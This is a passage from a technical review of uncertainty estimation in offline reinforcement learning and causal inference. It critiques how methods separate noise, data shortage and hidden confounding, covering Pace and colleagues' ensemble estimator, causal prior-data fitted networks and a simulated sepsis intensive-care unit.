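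The noise term for an action value depends on how many steps it covers. Suppose each step adds an independent random reward with variance $v$. A network that models the full return would estimate the noise as $v/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $50v$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If its targets use the average value of the next state, it would estimate only $v$. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses this one-step version. A single network, called the critic, outputs a mean and a variance for each action value and trains on the Gaussian loss above, with the target

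$$y=r+\gamma\,[\mu(s',a')-\beta\,\sigma(s',a')]$$

plus a term that rewards varied actions. The setting $\beta$ controls how pessimistic the target is about noise. The method learns online, by trying out actions in nine simulated tasks. In eight of them, it scored higher than a version that used the lower estimate of two critics instead, for example 3,364 against 944 on a hopping robot and 8,726 against 8,609 on a humanoid.

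However, Özalp chose $\beta$ separately for each task, and the best value on LunarLander was zero, so pessimism about noise cannot explain the higher score there. The estimated variance also includes more than noise. Six of the tasks have deterministic physics, so their variance must come from the policy's random choices and from targets that shift as the policy improves. Özalp counts all of this variance as aleatoric, although the shifting would end if training converged.

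Uncertainty can also encourage exploration. Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy offline and then continue training it in a simulator. They apply a last-layer Laplace approximation to the network that chooses actions, so the uncertainty is about which action to take rather than what an action is worth. They then draw several sets of weights and sample from the combined policy. Its variance is the average predicted variance plus the disagreement among the means, so the method uses both terms without separating them. Removing the Laplace approximation lowered the score for a hopping robot from 88.2 to 83.4, and from 48.0 to 30.8 when the friction had changed since the offline phase.

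### Benchmark tests of the split

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of them produce a distribution of predictions that the entropy formulas can split into estimates of noise and shortage of data. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The two estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, so the second added little to the first.

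Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They calculated it by comparing disagreement among human labellers, which served as the true noise, with the models' estimates of the shortage of data. The figure therefore depends partly on the kind of estimate being tested.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test. If noisy cases really are the ones with few records, accurate estimates must be correlated too. They changed one source of uncertainty at a time instead. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should affect only the shortage estimate. In the other they scrambled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should affect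 mainly the noise estimate. Their error score combines four correlations:

$$\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the estimates of noise and shortage of data, and $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the true amounts. The loss of accuracy in each experiment serves as a proxy for the true amounts. A method that separates the two perfectly scores 0. A method that tracked total uncertainty perfectly and reported it as both estimates would score 0.5, because the first two terms would be 0 and the last two would be 1.

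The table gives average scores over four data sets (two of images, one of wines and one of brain signals). DropConnect switches off connections instead of units, and Flipout draws random weights for one layer. The first column of scores uses the means and variances of the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, a method that *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes.

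| Method | Mean-and-variance split | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

All four mean-and-variance scores are worse than 0.5. With dropout, this split's estimate of data shortage did not fall consistently as the data grew. The entropy split did better with every method, and Flipout had the lowest average error, although de Jong and colleagues name deep ensembles as the best method overall.

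Most of the remaining error arose because one estimate picked up what the other was meant to measure. On CIFAR-10, the noise estimate rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. One likely reason is that networks trained on few records fit them too closely and so underestimate the noise. On ImageNet, a deep ensemble with the entropy split scored 0.248. Its shortage estimate was close to ideal, with a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. But its noise estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of changing the amount of data, which accounts for nearly all of the score.

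The score also depended on whether training started from a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained network scored 0.545, against 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network for ImageNet, which may have contributed to the high correlations they found. The score describes whole data sets, so a good score does not guarantee that a method correctly separates noise from shortage of data for an individual patient.

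A more direct test needs data for which the true amounts of noise and data shortage are known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, took the features of 13 real data sets and generated artificial outcomes from known random processes. They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks that varied in the type of process, the noise and the coverage of the training data. Across methods, rank correlations with the true amounts ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the shortage of data, so the shortage was harder to estimate. The best two methods used Gaussian processes, which make predictions less certain as inputs move away from the training data. One of them, SNGP, adds a Gaussian process to a neural network whose layers preserve distances between inputs.

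The true noise and the true shortage of data had an average correlation of 0.42 when shortage meant the variance among functions that remain plausible after seeing the data, which is the definition of epistemic uncertainty used here. Wizgall and colleagues prefer a broader definition that adds the network's bias, which is how far its prediction is from the average of those functions. The table shows how much the correlation between the estimates exceeded the true correlation under each definition.

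| Method | Correlation between estimates | Excess, variance only | Excess, variance and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Under the narrower definition, the ensemble and Laplace estimates of noise and shortage of data were no more correlated than the true values. This supports de Jong and colleagues' objection to using raw correlations, and it makes the 2024 results look less like a general failure. An estimate with low excess correlation can still be inaccurate, and ranking the methods by excess correlation gave a different order from ranking them by agreement with the true values. The study covers only numerical outcomes in tables, and results from artificial data may not carry over to real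 data. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* cites a 2024 study by Kahl and colleagues on dividing images into regions, in which separation in simulated data did not consistently transfer to real data.

These three benchmarks use fixed labels or measurements as targets rather than action values, so they don't test what happens when a network trains on its own estimates.

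### Estimates built for one task

Some researchers argue that an estimate need not cleanly separate noise from shortage of data if it works for its intended task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) recommends building the measure of uncertainty from the same loss function used to evaluate the task. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise conclude that no single method suits every purpose. Their best method for detecting corrupted images was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. This distance was almost unrelated to disagreement among human labellers, and its rank correlation with their noise estimate, the entropy of an ordinary network, was only 0.15.

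However, the Mahalanobis method had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the test used stronger ones. Wizgall and colleagues also found that results depended on the task. They trained models on white wines and scored how reliably the shortage estimate was higher for red wines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SNGP scored 0.98 and a deep ensemble 0.97. After they matched red and white wines by distance from the training data, the ensemble scored 0.67 and SNGP 0.55, although SNGP tracked the true uncertainty within the white wines far better.

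The defence is reasonable for a pessimistic policy, because the penalty has to be large where the estimated values are too high, and some noise in it may do little harm. The higher scores in Chenreddy and Delage's tests didn't require a correct split, but a hospital deciding whether to collect another 10,000 records needs one, because the decision depends on how much of the uncertainty those records would remove.

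### Why these estimates do not detect a hidden confounder

Even a correct split between noise and shortage of data would leave out confounding. The two-action example showed that no calculation on the records can distinguish World 1 from World 2. This applies to every estimate described so far, because each uses only the recorded states, actions and outcomes, plus random numbers for starting points, dropout or sampling. All of them can estimate A's observed mean correctly and still miss an error of 0.2 in A's value.

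Action values pass this error back to earlier decisions. If an earlier step always led to a patient who then got A, with no reward in between, the networks' estimate for that step would be $0.99\times0.6=0.594$, but its true value in World 2 is 0.396. Giving each network its own target would not help, because the networks would all still give the same wrong value. Pessimism wouldn't help either. With 1,000 uses of each action, subtracting one standard deviation lowers A from 0.6 to 0.585 and B from 0.5 to 0.484, so A still looks better.

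A hidden factor can still change the estimates indirectly, for example by making doctors use an action so rarely that the networks' predictions about it differ. But a written protocol could make the action just as rare without confounding. Chenreddy and Delage call a behaviour policy "biased" when it avoids some actions. Their simulated policies chose actions based on the recorded state, so their results concern gaps in coverage, not hidden confounding. To estimate the confounding term, Pace and colleagues train an ensemble of models that each include a hidden factor, so that the models can make the same predictions about the records but assign different values to a policy.

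## Estimating the confounding term with many latent-variable models

Pace and colleagues estimate the confounding term as the variance of the action values predicted by an ensemble of 10 to 15 models. Each model represents one compatible world and has to infer the hidden factor as a latent variable.

### The networks in one model

Each model is a variational autoencoder, a common type of latent-variable network, with three parts. An encoder reads a patient's trajectory and outputs a distribution for $z$, $\nu_w(z\mid\tau)$. A policy network estimates how likely a doctor who knew $z$ was to choose each action, $\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)$. A value network estimates $Q^{\pi_b}_w(s,a,z)$, the return from taking an action and then leaving all later choices to the doctors.

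The two-action example shows what an ideal encoder would output. In World 2, 585 of the 600 patients who recovered after A have $z=1$, so the encoder should give such a patient a 97.5% chance of $z=1$. For patients who got A and did not recover, the figure is 315 out of 400, or 79%. For patients who got B, it is 10%, whatever the result. In the real models, $z$ is a list of 1 to 16 numbers, and the encoder outputs a bell curve for each. The simulator encoder is an ordinary network with three hidden layers. The hospital data encoder is a small transformer that takes up to ten entries of a patient's history as input.

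A compatible world has to reproduce the patient's next chart, but none of the three networks predicts it. A model can therefore fit the doctors' choices and the returns without being part of any complete world that matches the records.

### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts all three networks together to maximise an evidence lower bound, which is a quantity that cannot exceed the log-probability of the data under the model. In the 2024 version it is

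$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\tau,\;z\sim\nu_w(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)+\alpha\log Q^{\pi_b}_w(s,a,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\nu_w(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The policy term, $\log\pi_{b,w}$, is high when the model gives a high probability to the action the doctor took. The value term does the same for returns. It is a log probability because the value network sorts returns into 200 levels instead of predicting one number. The last term measures how far the encoder's distribution for a patient departs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, which discourages unnecessary use of $z$. In the 2023 preprint, Pace and colleagues put $\alpha$ on the policy term instead, which only rescales the objective.

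The table applies this objective to the two-action example. It assumes ideal networks, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and a prior that makes $z=0$ and $z=1$ equally likely. The figures are averages per patient.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | −0.693 | −0.325 |
| Value term | −0.683 | −0.659 |
| Departure from the prior | 0 | −0.392 |
| Total | −1.376 | −1.376 |

World 2 predicts the doctors' choices much better once $z$ is known, but the last term offsets this gain. The totals must be equal because, with these settings, the objective equals the log-probability of the records, which is the same in both worlds.

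Other values of $\beta$ break the tie. At $\beta=2$, World 2 scores −1.768 and World 1 still scores −1.376, so training would favour a model that ignores $z$. At $\beta=0.5$, World 2 scores −1.180, so training would favour a model that uses $z$. The choice of $\beta$ can therefore determine whether a trained model contains a confounder. Pace and colleagues suggest tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by how well a model predicts held-out records, but those records contain no evidence about which world is true.

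With several decisions per patient, the design also favours explanations that involve $z$. The policy network's only inputs are the current chart and $z$, and in the hospital data the chart leaves out the fluids and vasopressors that the patient is already getting. If a drip keeps running because nobody changed it, the patient's treatment will look similar from hour to hour, and the model can account for that only through $z$. These networks cannot represent the earlier example, in which there is no hidden factor and the second choice depends on the first.

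### Reading off the three terms

Pace and colleagues give each model a random number of dimensions for $z$ (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and a random prior variance for each dimension (1, 0.1 or 0.01), then train it on five bootstraps of the records. They use 10 worlds for the simulator and 15 for the hospital data, which makes 50 trained models for the simulator and 75 for the hospital data.

Write $\mu_{wk}$ and $\sigma^2_{wk}$ for the mean and variance that world $w$ predicts when trained on bootstrap $k$, and $\bar\mu_w$ for the average of a world's $K$ means. The estimates are

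$$\text{noise}=\operatorname*{avg}_{w,k}\,\sigma^2_{wk}\,,\qquad \text{shortage of data}=\operatorname*{avg}_{w}\,\mathrm{Var}_k(\mu_{wk})\,,\qquad \text{confounding}=\mathrm{Var}_w(\bar\mu_w)$$

The noise figure comes from the value network, which models returns under the doctors' policy, while the confounding figure is for the new policy. The three numbers therefore need not add up to the variance of any one action value, whereas the terms in the theorem do.

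Varying the prior variance adds less variety than it seems to. A network can multiply $z$ by ten in its first layer, so a prior with variance 0.01 allows exactly the same worlds as a prior with variance 1. Training can still reach different solutions under different variances, but the spread then reflects how training happened to go rather than the range of compatible worlds.

Pace and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 worlds and chose the smallest number that gave about the same average confounding term as the largest. This shows that adding more models built in the same way would hardly change the average, but the method may still miss some kinds of compatible world, and the estimate for a single action can still be rough. If the worlds' values are normally distributed, a variance estimated from ten of them has a standard error of about 47% of the true variance.

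### A leak from shortage of data into confounding

Five bootstraps are too few to average out the effect of limited records. Suppose world $w$ would give A the value $q_w$ with unlimited records, and each bootstrap adds an independent error $e_{wk}$ with variance $v$. The world's average is then

$$\bar\mu_w=q_w+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_{wk}$$

The average of $K$ independent errors has variance $v/K$. With many worlds, the estimates therefore come out, on average, as

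$$\text{confounding}=\mathrm{Var}_w(q_w)+\frac{v}{K}\,,\qquad \text{shortage of data}=v-\frac{v}{K}$$

At $K=5$, a fifth of the variance due to shortage of data is counted in the confounding term. The table shows the effect in the two-action example, where $v$ is 0.24 divided by the number of recorded uses of A.

| Recorded uses of A | Variance due to shortage of data | Reported confounding, true value 0.01 | Reported confounding, true value 0 |
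|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.0196 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0105 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.000024 | 0.0100 | 0.000005 |

The leak is minor when an action has been used 100 or more times. With only five uses, an unconfounded action looks almost as confounded as A really is. An average over all situations can hide this because rare actions contribute little to the average, but a penalty applies to each action separately.

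The leak would be smaller if every world used the same five resamples, since the errors would then tend to move all the worlds together. Pace and colleagues do not specify whether the worlds share resamples. Random differences in training would leak in either case. The published method does not include the standard statistical correction, which is to estimate $v$ from the spread within worlds (dividing by $K-1$) and subtract $v/K$ from the spread between them.

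### Re-weighting from the doctors' policy to a new one

The value network describes patients as the doctors treated them, so the method still has to remove the doctors' influence on who got which action. The formula in the main text of the 2024 paper is

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu_w(z)}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b,w}(a\mid s,z)}\,Q^{\pi_b}_w(s,a,z)\right]$$

The fraction gives more weight to values of $z$ for which the doctors rarely chose the action. If the new policy picks A half the time in World 2, patients with $z=1$ get weight $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, and those with $z=0$ get $0.5/0.1$, or 5.

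These weights correct the mix of patients who got A, 90% of whom have $z=1$. If $z$ comes from its distribution given the recorded action, the result is

$$0.9\times\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}\times0.65+0.1\times\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\times0.15=0.40$$

This is A's interventional value. The printed formula instead draws $z$ from its overall distribution, in which both values are equally common:

$$0.5\times\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}\times0.65+0.5\times\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\times0.15=0.556$$

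The overall distribution already has the right mix, so the weights correct it a second time. The error for B is worse. The table includes the confounding term for the case where World 1, in which A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, gets equal weight.

| Distribution used for $z$ | A in World 2 | B in World 2 | Confounding term for A | Confounding term for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the recorded action | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
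| Overall | 0.556 | 1.389 | 0.0005 | 0.198 |

An average reward of 1.389 is impossible when no reward exceeds 1. The second row also shows B as more uncertain than A, although B has the same value in both worlds and A does not. A policy that avoided uncertain actions would then avoid B and choose A.

In the 2023 preprint, Pace and colleagues draw $z$ from the encoder and average over trajectories in the data set, and an appendix to the 2024 paper uses the same formula. The result is 0.40 if the average covers only the patients who got A. If it covers everyone, the encoder's distributions average to the overall distribution, and the result is 0.556 again. Neither the preprint nor the appendix specifies which patients to include, so a reader would have to check the code released with the paper.

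The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a separate problem, because an action value is the return once the action has been chosen and should not depend on the policy's probability of choosing it. The factor did not distort the result of 0.40 because the new policy and the doctors both picked A half the time. For a policy that always picks A, the same calculation gives 0.80. Replacing $\pi(a\mid s)$ with the doctors' overall probability of the action would give 0.40 for every policy. The published algorithm uses a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Taken literally, the formula then gives every other action a value of zero in all worlds, so those actions have no confounding term.

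Pace and colleagues also tried a simpler calculation, which averages the value network's output over the prior for $z$ without re-weighting, and they call the results promising. In World 2 this gives 0.40 directly, provided the prior matches how common each value of $z$ is.

Each of these versions corrects only one decision. The value network estimates returns as if doctors made every later choice, and doctors choose with knowledge of $z$. Suppose each patient in World 2 gets two treatments with the same $z$, and the new policy tosses a coin each time. After A at the first step, the second step is worth 0.45 on average under the new policy but 0.55 under the doctors. Ignoring discounting, the corrected estimate is therefore 0.95 instead of 0.85. In both of Pace and colleagues' data sets a stay can last 20 steps, so the estimate can still reflect the doctors' knowledge of $z$ in up to 19 later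 choices. The confounding term leaves out disagreement between worlds about those choices under the new policy.

### Missing worlds and badly fitted ones

Even with a correct formula, a few trained models can miss important worlds. Without any limit on confounding, A's value could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, yet ten models might all put it between 0.5 and 0.6. The method can also overestimate the confounding term. It sets no minimum fit, so a badly trained model adds to the variance even if it doesn't fit the records.

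*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) showed how such errors arise in CEVAE, a similar network that infers a hidden confounder from recorded proxies. In the paper's basic tests, the correct effect was identifiable and a known formula recovered it, so any error came from the network.

When all variables are normally distributed, a simple model with one latent dimension provably finds the right effect, given unlimited records and perfect training. With a redundant second dimension, some starting points led to a wrong effect, although the training objective was indistinguishable from that of a correct model. Random starting points rarely caused this error, because variational autoencoders tend to leave surplus dimensions unused. When the researchers forced a ten-dimensional model to use its surplus dimensions, its estimates were systematically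 wrong. Too few dimensions can also cause errors. When the proxies included a lot of irrelevant noise, one dimension was not enough but two were.

The assumed distribution of the hidden confounder mattered too. When the real confounder had two values and the model assumed a bell curve, the estimates were reasonable but did not converge to the right effect as records accumulated. In another test, Rissanen and Marttinen added copies of the proxies, and the model learned to reproduce the proxies but failed to capture the confounder. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed this, but lowering it further brought back errors, and with real data nobody would know the right weight.

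Pace and colleagues' networks are not trained to reproduce the chart, so they avoid the trouble with copied proxies in that form. The other results apply more directly. The networks differ in the number of dimensions, so they may disagree even when only one world is compatible with the records. They all assume a bell-curve prior, so they could also agree on a wrong value. Pace and colleagues cite this work as a reason to seek a plausible set of models instead of the true confounder. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether the set is a good one. They acknowledge that how best to approximate the compatible worlds is unresolved.

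One check suggests that the models can overestimate confounding. In a simulation with a confounding strength of 46, eight of the ten trained models had a higher strength and were discarded. However, this measure takes the largest ratio found in any state, so one extreme prediction is enough to disqualify a model.

### Turning disagreement into pessimism

To learn a policy, Pace and colleagues add a penalty for confounding to conservative Q-learning. The new training target is

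$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the confounding term and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Pace and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1 and kept the policy that did best in off-policy evaluation on validation records. If those records also lack $z$, the evaluation is confounded too and could favor a policy that repeats the original error. Pace and colleagues note that experts may be needed here to choose $\lambda$, which weakens their argument that the method depends less on expert judgment than sensitivity analysis does.

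The penalty lowers the value estimated from the records but does not correct it for confounding. In the two-action example, A has an observed mean of 0.6, so a confounding term of 0.01 gives it a penalised value of $0.6-0.01\lambda$. The policy switches to B, valued at 0.5, only if $\lambda$ is above 10. Penalties add up over a stay, so smaller values of $\lambda$ can matter more there than in this example. When $\gamma=0.99$, a constant penalty at each of 20 steps lowers the value at the first step by about 18 times the penalty.

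No value of $\lambda$ helps when both actions are equally uncertain. In the earlier example of patients with grey skin, the drug raises survival from 60% to 70%, but the records show 58% with it and 72% without it. Suppose half the weight goes to that world and half to one without confounding. Each action's value then differs by 0.12 between the worlds, so both have a confounding term of 0.0036. The penalty lowers both values equally, and the policy still withholds a drug that works. The penalty helps when the action that looks too good is also more uncertain.

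Pace and colleagues also describe other ways to use the confounding term:

| Method | What it changes | Effect in the two-action example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The target considers only next actions with $u$ below a limit | Excludes A if the limit is below 0.01 |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts $\lambda u$ from the reward in a learned simulator | Same as the main penalty for one decision |
| Re-weighting of samples | Multiplies each record's training loss by $\lambda/u$ | None if each action has its own adjustable value |
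| Worst case | Uses the lowest value that any world gives the action | Chooses B (0.5 against 0.4) |

Re-weighting the samples has no effect in the example because every record of A gets the same weight, so the best fit for A is still 0.6. Re-weighting can matter in a large network, where fitting one action affects the estimates for others, or when the network imitates doctors and learns mainly from choices that look unconfounded. The worst case, which appears only in the 2024 version, comes closest to the bounds discussed earlier, but one badly trained model can determine the result.

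### Networks pre-trained on simulated causal systems

Another approach trains a single network, called a prior-data fitted network (PFN), on a huge number of invented data sets for which the right answer is known. Given a new data set, the PFN outputs a prediction without further training.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applied this to treatment effects. The software draws a random causal system, generates records from it, and then generates the outcomes of treatments imposed from outside. The network is given only the records and is trained to predict those outcomes across millions of such systems, some with hidden confounders. It has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

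Robertson and colleagues prove that this training brings the predictions as close as possible, on average over the simulated systems, to the true distributions of outcomes under treatment. They stress that this does not make every causal effect estimable. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, explain that whether an effect is identifiable depends on which systems are allowed. If all training systems that match a data set have the same effect, the effect is identifiable. Otherwise the best prediction is an average of their effects, weighted by how often each system appears in training.

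Suppose half the training systems that match the two-action records are like World 1 and half are like World 2. With plenty of records, the ideal prediction is that 50% of patients would recover after A. These equal shares are the world weights again. Here the designer sets them explicitly through the simulator, whereas in Pace and colleagues' method they depend on how the training turns out.

The prediction does not show this disagreement, however, because a treatment known to cure exactly half of patients would get the same 50%. For an outcome measured on a scale, disagreement between systems can widen the predicted distribution, but noise widens it too. Robertson and colleagues tested the network on 100 simulated data sets with a hidden confounder and an effect that was not identifiable. The predicted distributions were wide, and their intervals contained the true outcomes about as often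 as they should. This is good evidence that the total uncertainty is right for systems like those in training, but the test does not separate confounding from the other causes of uncertainty. Robertson and colleagues also leave open how the predictions relate to formal bounds.

*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) claims that existing networks of this kind output only a single estimate and cannot flag unidentifiable effects. The first part is wrong for Do-PFN, which outputs a distribution, but users still can't tell why a distribution is wide.

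Other networks are trained only on systems without hidden confounding. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) describes CausalPFN this way. Under such training, World 2 has no weight, and the ideal answer for A is 60%, with confidence that grows as records accumulate. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) finds that such networks differ mainly in the causal structures their training assumes. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) uses the term "prior-induced confounding bias" for the distortion that results when the simulated systems differ from the real one.

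These assumptions affect accuracy even when the effect is identifiable. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares the networks in a setting where the records include every confounder and in a "front-door" setting, where a confounder is hidden but a recorded intermediate step carries the whole effect. CausalPFN's error rose from 0.208 in the first setting to 0.485 in the second, while Do-PFN's barely changed, from 0.360 to 0.368. A method built for the front-door setting had an error of 0.227 there, so training on many kinds of system made Do-PFN more robust but not especially accurate.

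Several networks from 2026 output a range instead. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network that takes a data set and an assumed limit on confounding and returns lower and upper bounds. This saves computation, but the user still has to supply the limit. *IV-ICL* (2026) works on data with an instrument and takes its bounds from the quantiles of a predicted distribution of effects. Such bounds depend on the training systems as well as on the records. If 99% of the training systems that match the records were like World 1 and 1% were like World 2, a 95% interval would leave out World 2, although it fits the records just as well. *IV-ICL* therefore uses training systems with a wide range of effects. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) goes further and gives some weight to every causal system whose recorded variables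 take discrete values, such as yes or no. No such system is excluded outright, but a rare one can still fall outside an interval.

These networks cannot yet replace Pace and colleagues' estimator, because a treatment policy for intensive care needs the value of an action that is followed by many further decisions. Do-PFN handles one yes-or-no treatment, and the temporal paper describes all earlier causal networks of this type as limited to a single outcome per patient.

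## Experiments in simulators

In hospital records, nobody can check an estimate of confounding, because the hidden factor is missing and the same patients cannot go through a different treatment. In a simulator, the researcher programs the hidden factor and so knows the true value of every action. The researcher can vary how strongly the simulated doctors react to the factor, delete it from the records, and test the learned policy on new simulated patients. However, a method may do well only because it suits the world the researcher chose to simulate.

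### Three actions and 5,000 records

Pace and colleagues ran their smallest test on a single decision with three actions and a hidden factor that takes two values. They generated 5,000 records, about a third of them for each action.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True observed mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Estimate ± epistemic uncertainty | 0.59 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
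| True interventional value | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Estimate ± confounding-induced uncertainty | 0.46 ± 0.29 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.28 |

Ordinary offline learning chooses actions by their observed means, so it picks $a_0$ or $a_2$, each of which has a true value of 0.41. A penalty for epistemic uncertainty would not change this choice, because that uncertainty is 0.02 for all three actions. With a penalty for confounding, the policy picks $a_1$, which has a true value of 0.5 and is the best choice when $z$ is unobserved.

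The method did not remove the bias from its estimates. It estimated the value of $a_2$ at 0.59, when the true value is 0.41, so without the penalty its interventional estimates would also have favoured $a_2$. It made the right choice only because of the uncertainty figures. The actions $a_0$ and $a_2$ have the same true value, and the gap of 0.13 between their estimates is about what chance would produce in an ensemble of ten worlds.

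Those figures are probably standard deviations, since the variance of values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. If so, all three true values lie within two standard deviations of the estimates. But the small figure for $a_1$ is hard to justify. If rewards are 0 or 1, then with no other assumption the true value can lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.87 for $a_0$ and $a_2$, and from 0.17 to 0.83 for $a_1$. These ranges are equally wide, so the records give no reason to think that $a_1$ is less confounded than the others.

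For example, suppose the doctors gave $a_1$ to 60% of patients with $z=1$ and 6.7% of those with $z=0$, and split the remaining patients evenly between $a_0$ and $a_2$. If $a_1$ works for 54% of patients with $z=1$ and 14% of those with $z=0$, its observed mean reward is still 0.5, but its average would be only 0.34 if every patient received it. If $a_0$ and $a_2$ work for 60% of patients regardless of $z$, the records have the same distribution as before. The table gives the average reward of each choice in three worlds that fit the records.

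| World | Choosing $a_1$ | Choosing $a_0$ or $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The one that Pace and colleagues simulated | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| No hidden factor | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only $a_1$ is confounded | 0.34 | 0.60 |

An ensemble trained on records from any of these worlds would produce the same output, apart from random variation. The penalised policy gains 0.09 in the simulated world and loses 0.10 or 0.26 in the others. The ensemble's confidence about $a_1$ must come from something other than the average rewards, such as an assumed shape for the reward distribution or a bias in the training.

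### A simulated intensive-care unit

The larger test uses a sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag introduced in 2019. At each step, a simulated doctor turns antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, which makes eight possible actions. The simulator tracks the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and glucose. Under the rules in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), a patient dies when at least three of these measurements are abnormal, and goes home when all four are normal and no treatment is active. Discharge earns a reward of 1 and death a reward of −1, and a stay lasts at most 20 steps. The hidden factor is whether the patient has diabetes.

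Pace and colleagues simulated patients, 20% of whom had diabetes. The simulated doctor knew who had it and followed the best policy for each group, but took a random action 10% of the time. They recorded 10,000 steps and left diabetes status out of the data. The simulator is designed so that diabetes confounds only the effect of vasopressors.

To weaken the confounding, Pace and colleagues changed how the doctor treats diabetics. The doctor now follows the policy for diabetics with probability $p$ when treating them, and otherwise follows the policy for everyone else. The confounding strength $\Gamma$ is 1 at $p=0$ and rises quickly with $p$. If random actions are spread evenly over all eight, the doctor chooses an action that is best only for diabetics with probability 0.0125 for other patients and $0.0125+0.9p$ for diabetics. The ratio is $1+72p$, so $\Gamma=15$ requires a $p$ of only about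 0.2. This calculation gives a maximum $\Gamma$ of 73, but Pace and colleagues report 100 for the original policy, so they may have measured it differently.

Changing $p$ also changes the quality of care in the records. At $\Gamma=1$ the doctor treats diabetics as if they did not have the disease. If a learned policy does better or worse at another value of $\Gamma$, that may be partly because it learned from a better or worse doctor.

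The simulator suits the estimator in one respect, because it contains a fixed $z$ like the one the estimator's models use to explain lasting patterns in a patient's treatment. The experiments may also contain an unintended hidden factor. The simulator's state normally includes which treatments are already running, but Pace and colleagues describe a state with only the four measurements. If the doctor's policy took running treatments into account, the learner was missing a second influence on the doctor's choices, even at $\Gamma=1$.

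### Whether each measure follows its own cause

Pace and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time, much as de Jong and colleagues did with image classifiers. They started from 864 trajectories, no added reward noise and a confounding strength of $\Gamma=15$. They changed either the number of trajectories, the variance of the final reward (from 0 to 0.4) or $\Gamma$ (from 1 to 100). Epistemic uncertainty fell most with more trajectories, aleatoric uncertainty rose most with reward noise, and confounding-induced uncertainty rose most with $\Gamma$.

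Each measure responded most to its own cause, but also to others. Some overlap is unavoidable with this estimator. Its confounding term includes part of the effect of the shortage of data, so it should fall slightly as trajectories are added. Pace and colleagues' statement that more data cannot reduce this term is true of the quantity they define, but not of their estimate.

The plots show averages over all combinations of state and action, but the penalty is applied to individual actions, where the estimates could be much worse than they are on average. Pace and colleagues do break the confounding term down by treatment, and it is highest for vasopressors given alone. They take this as evidence that the measure identifies the confounded treatment.

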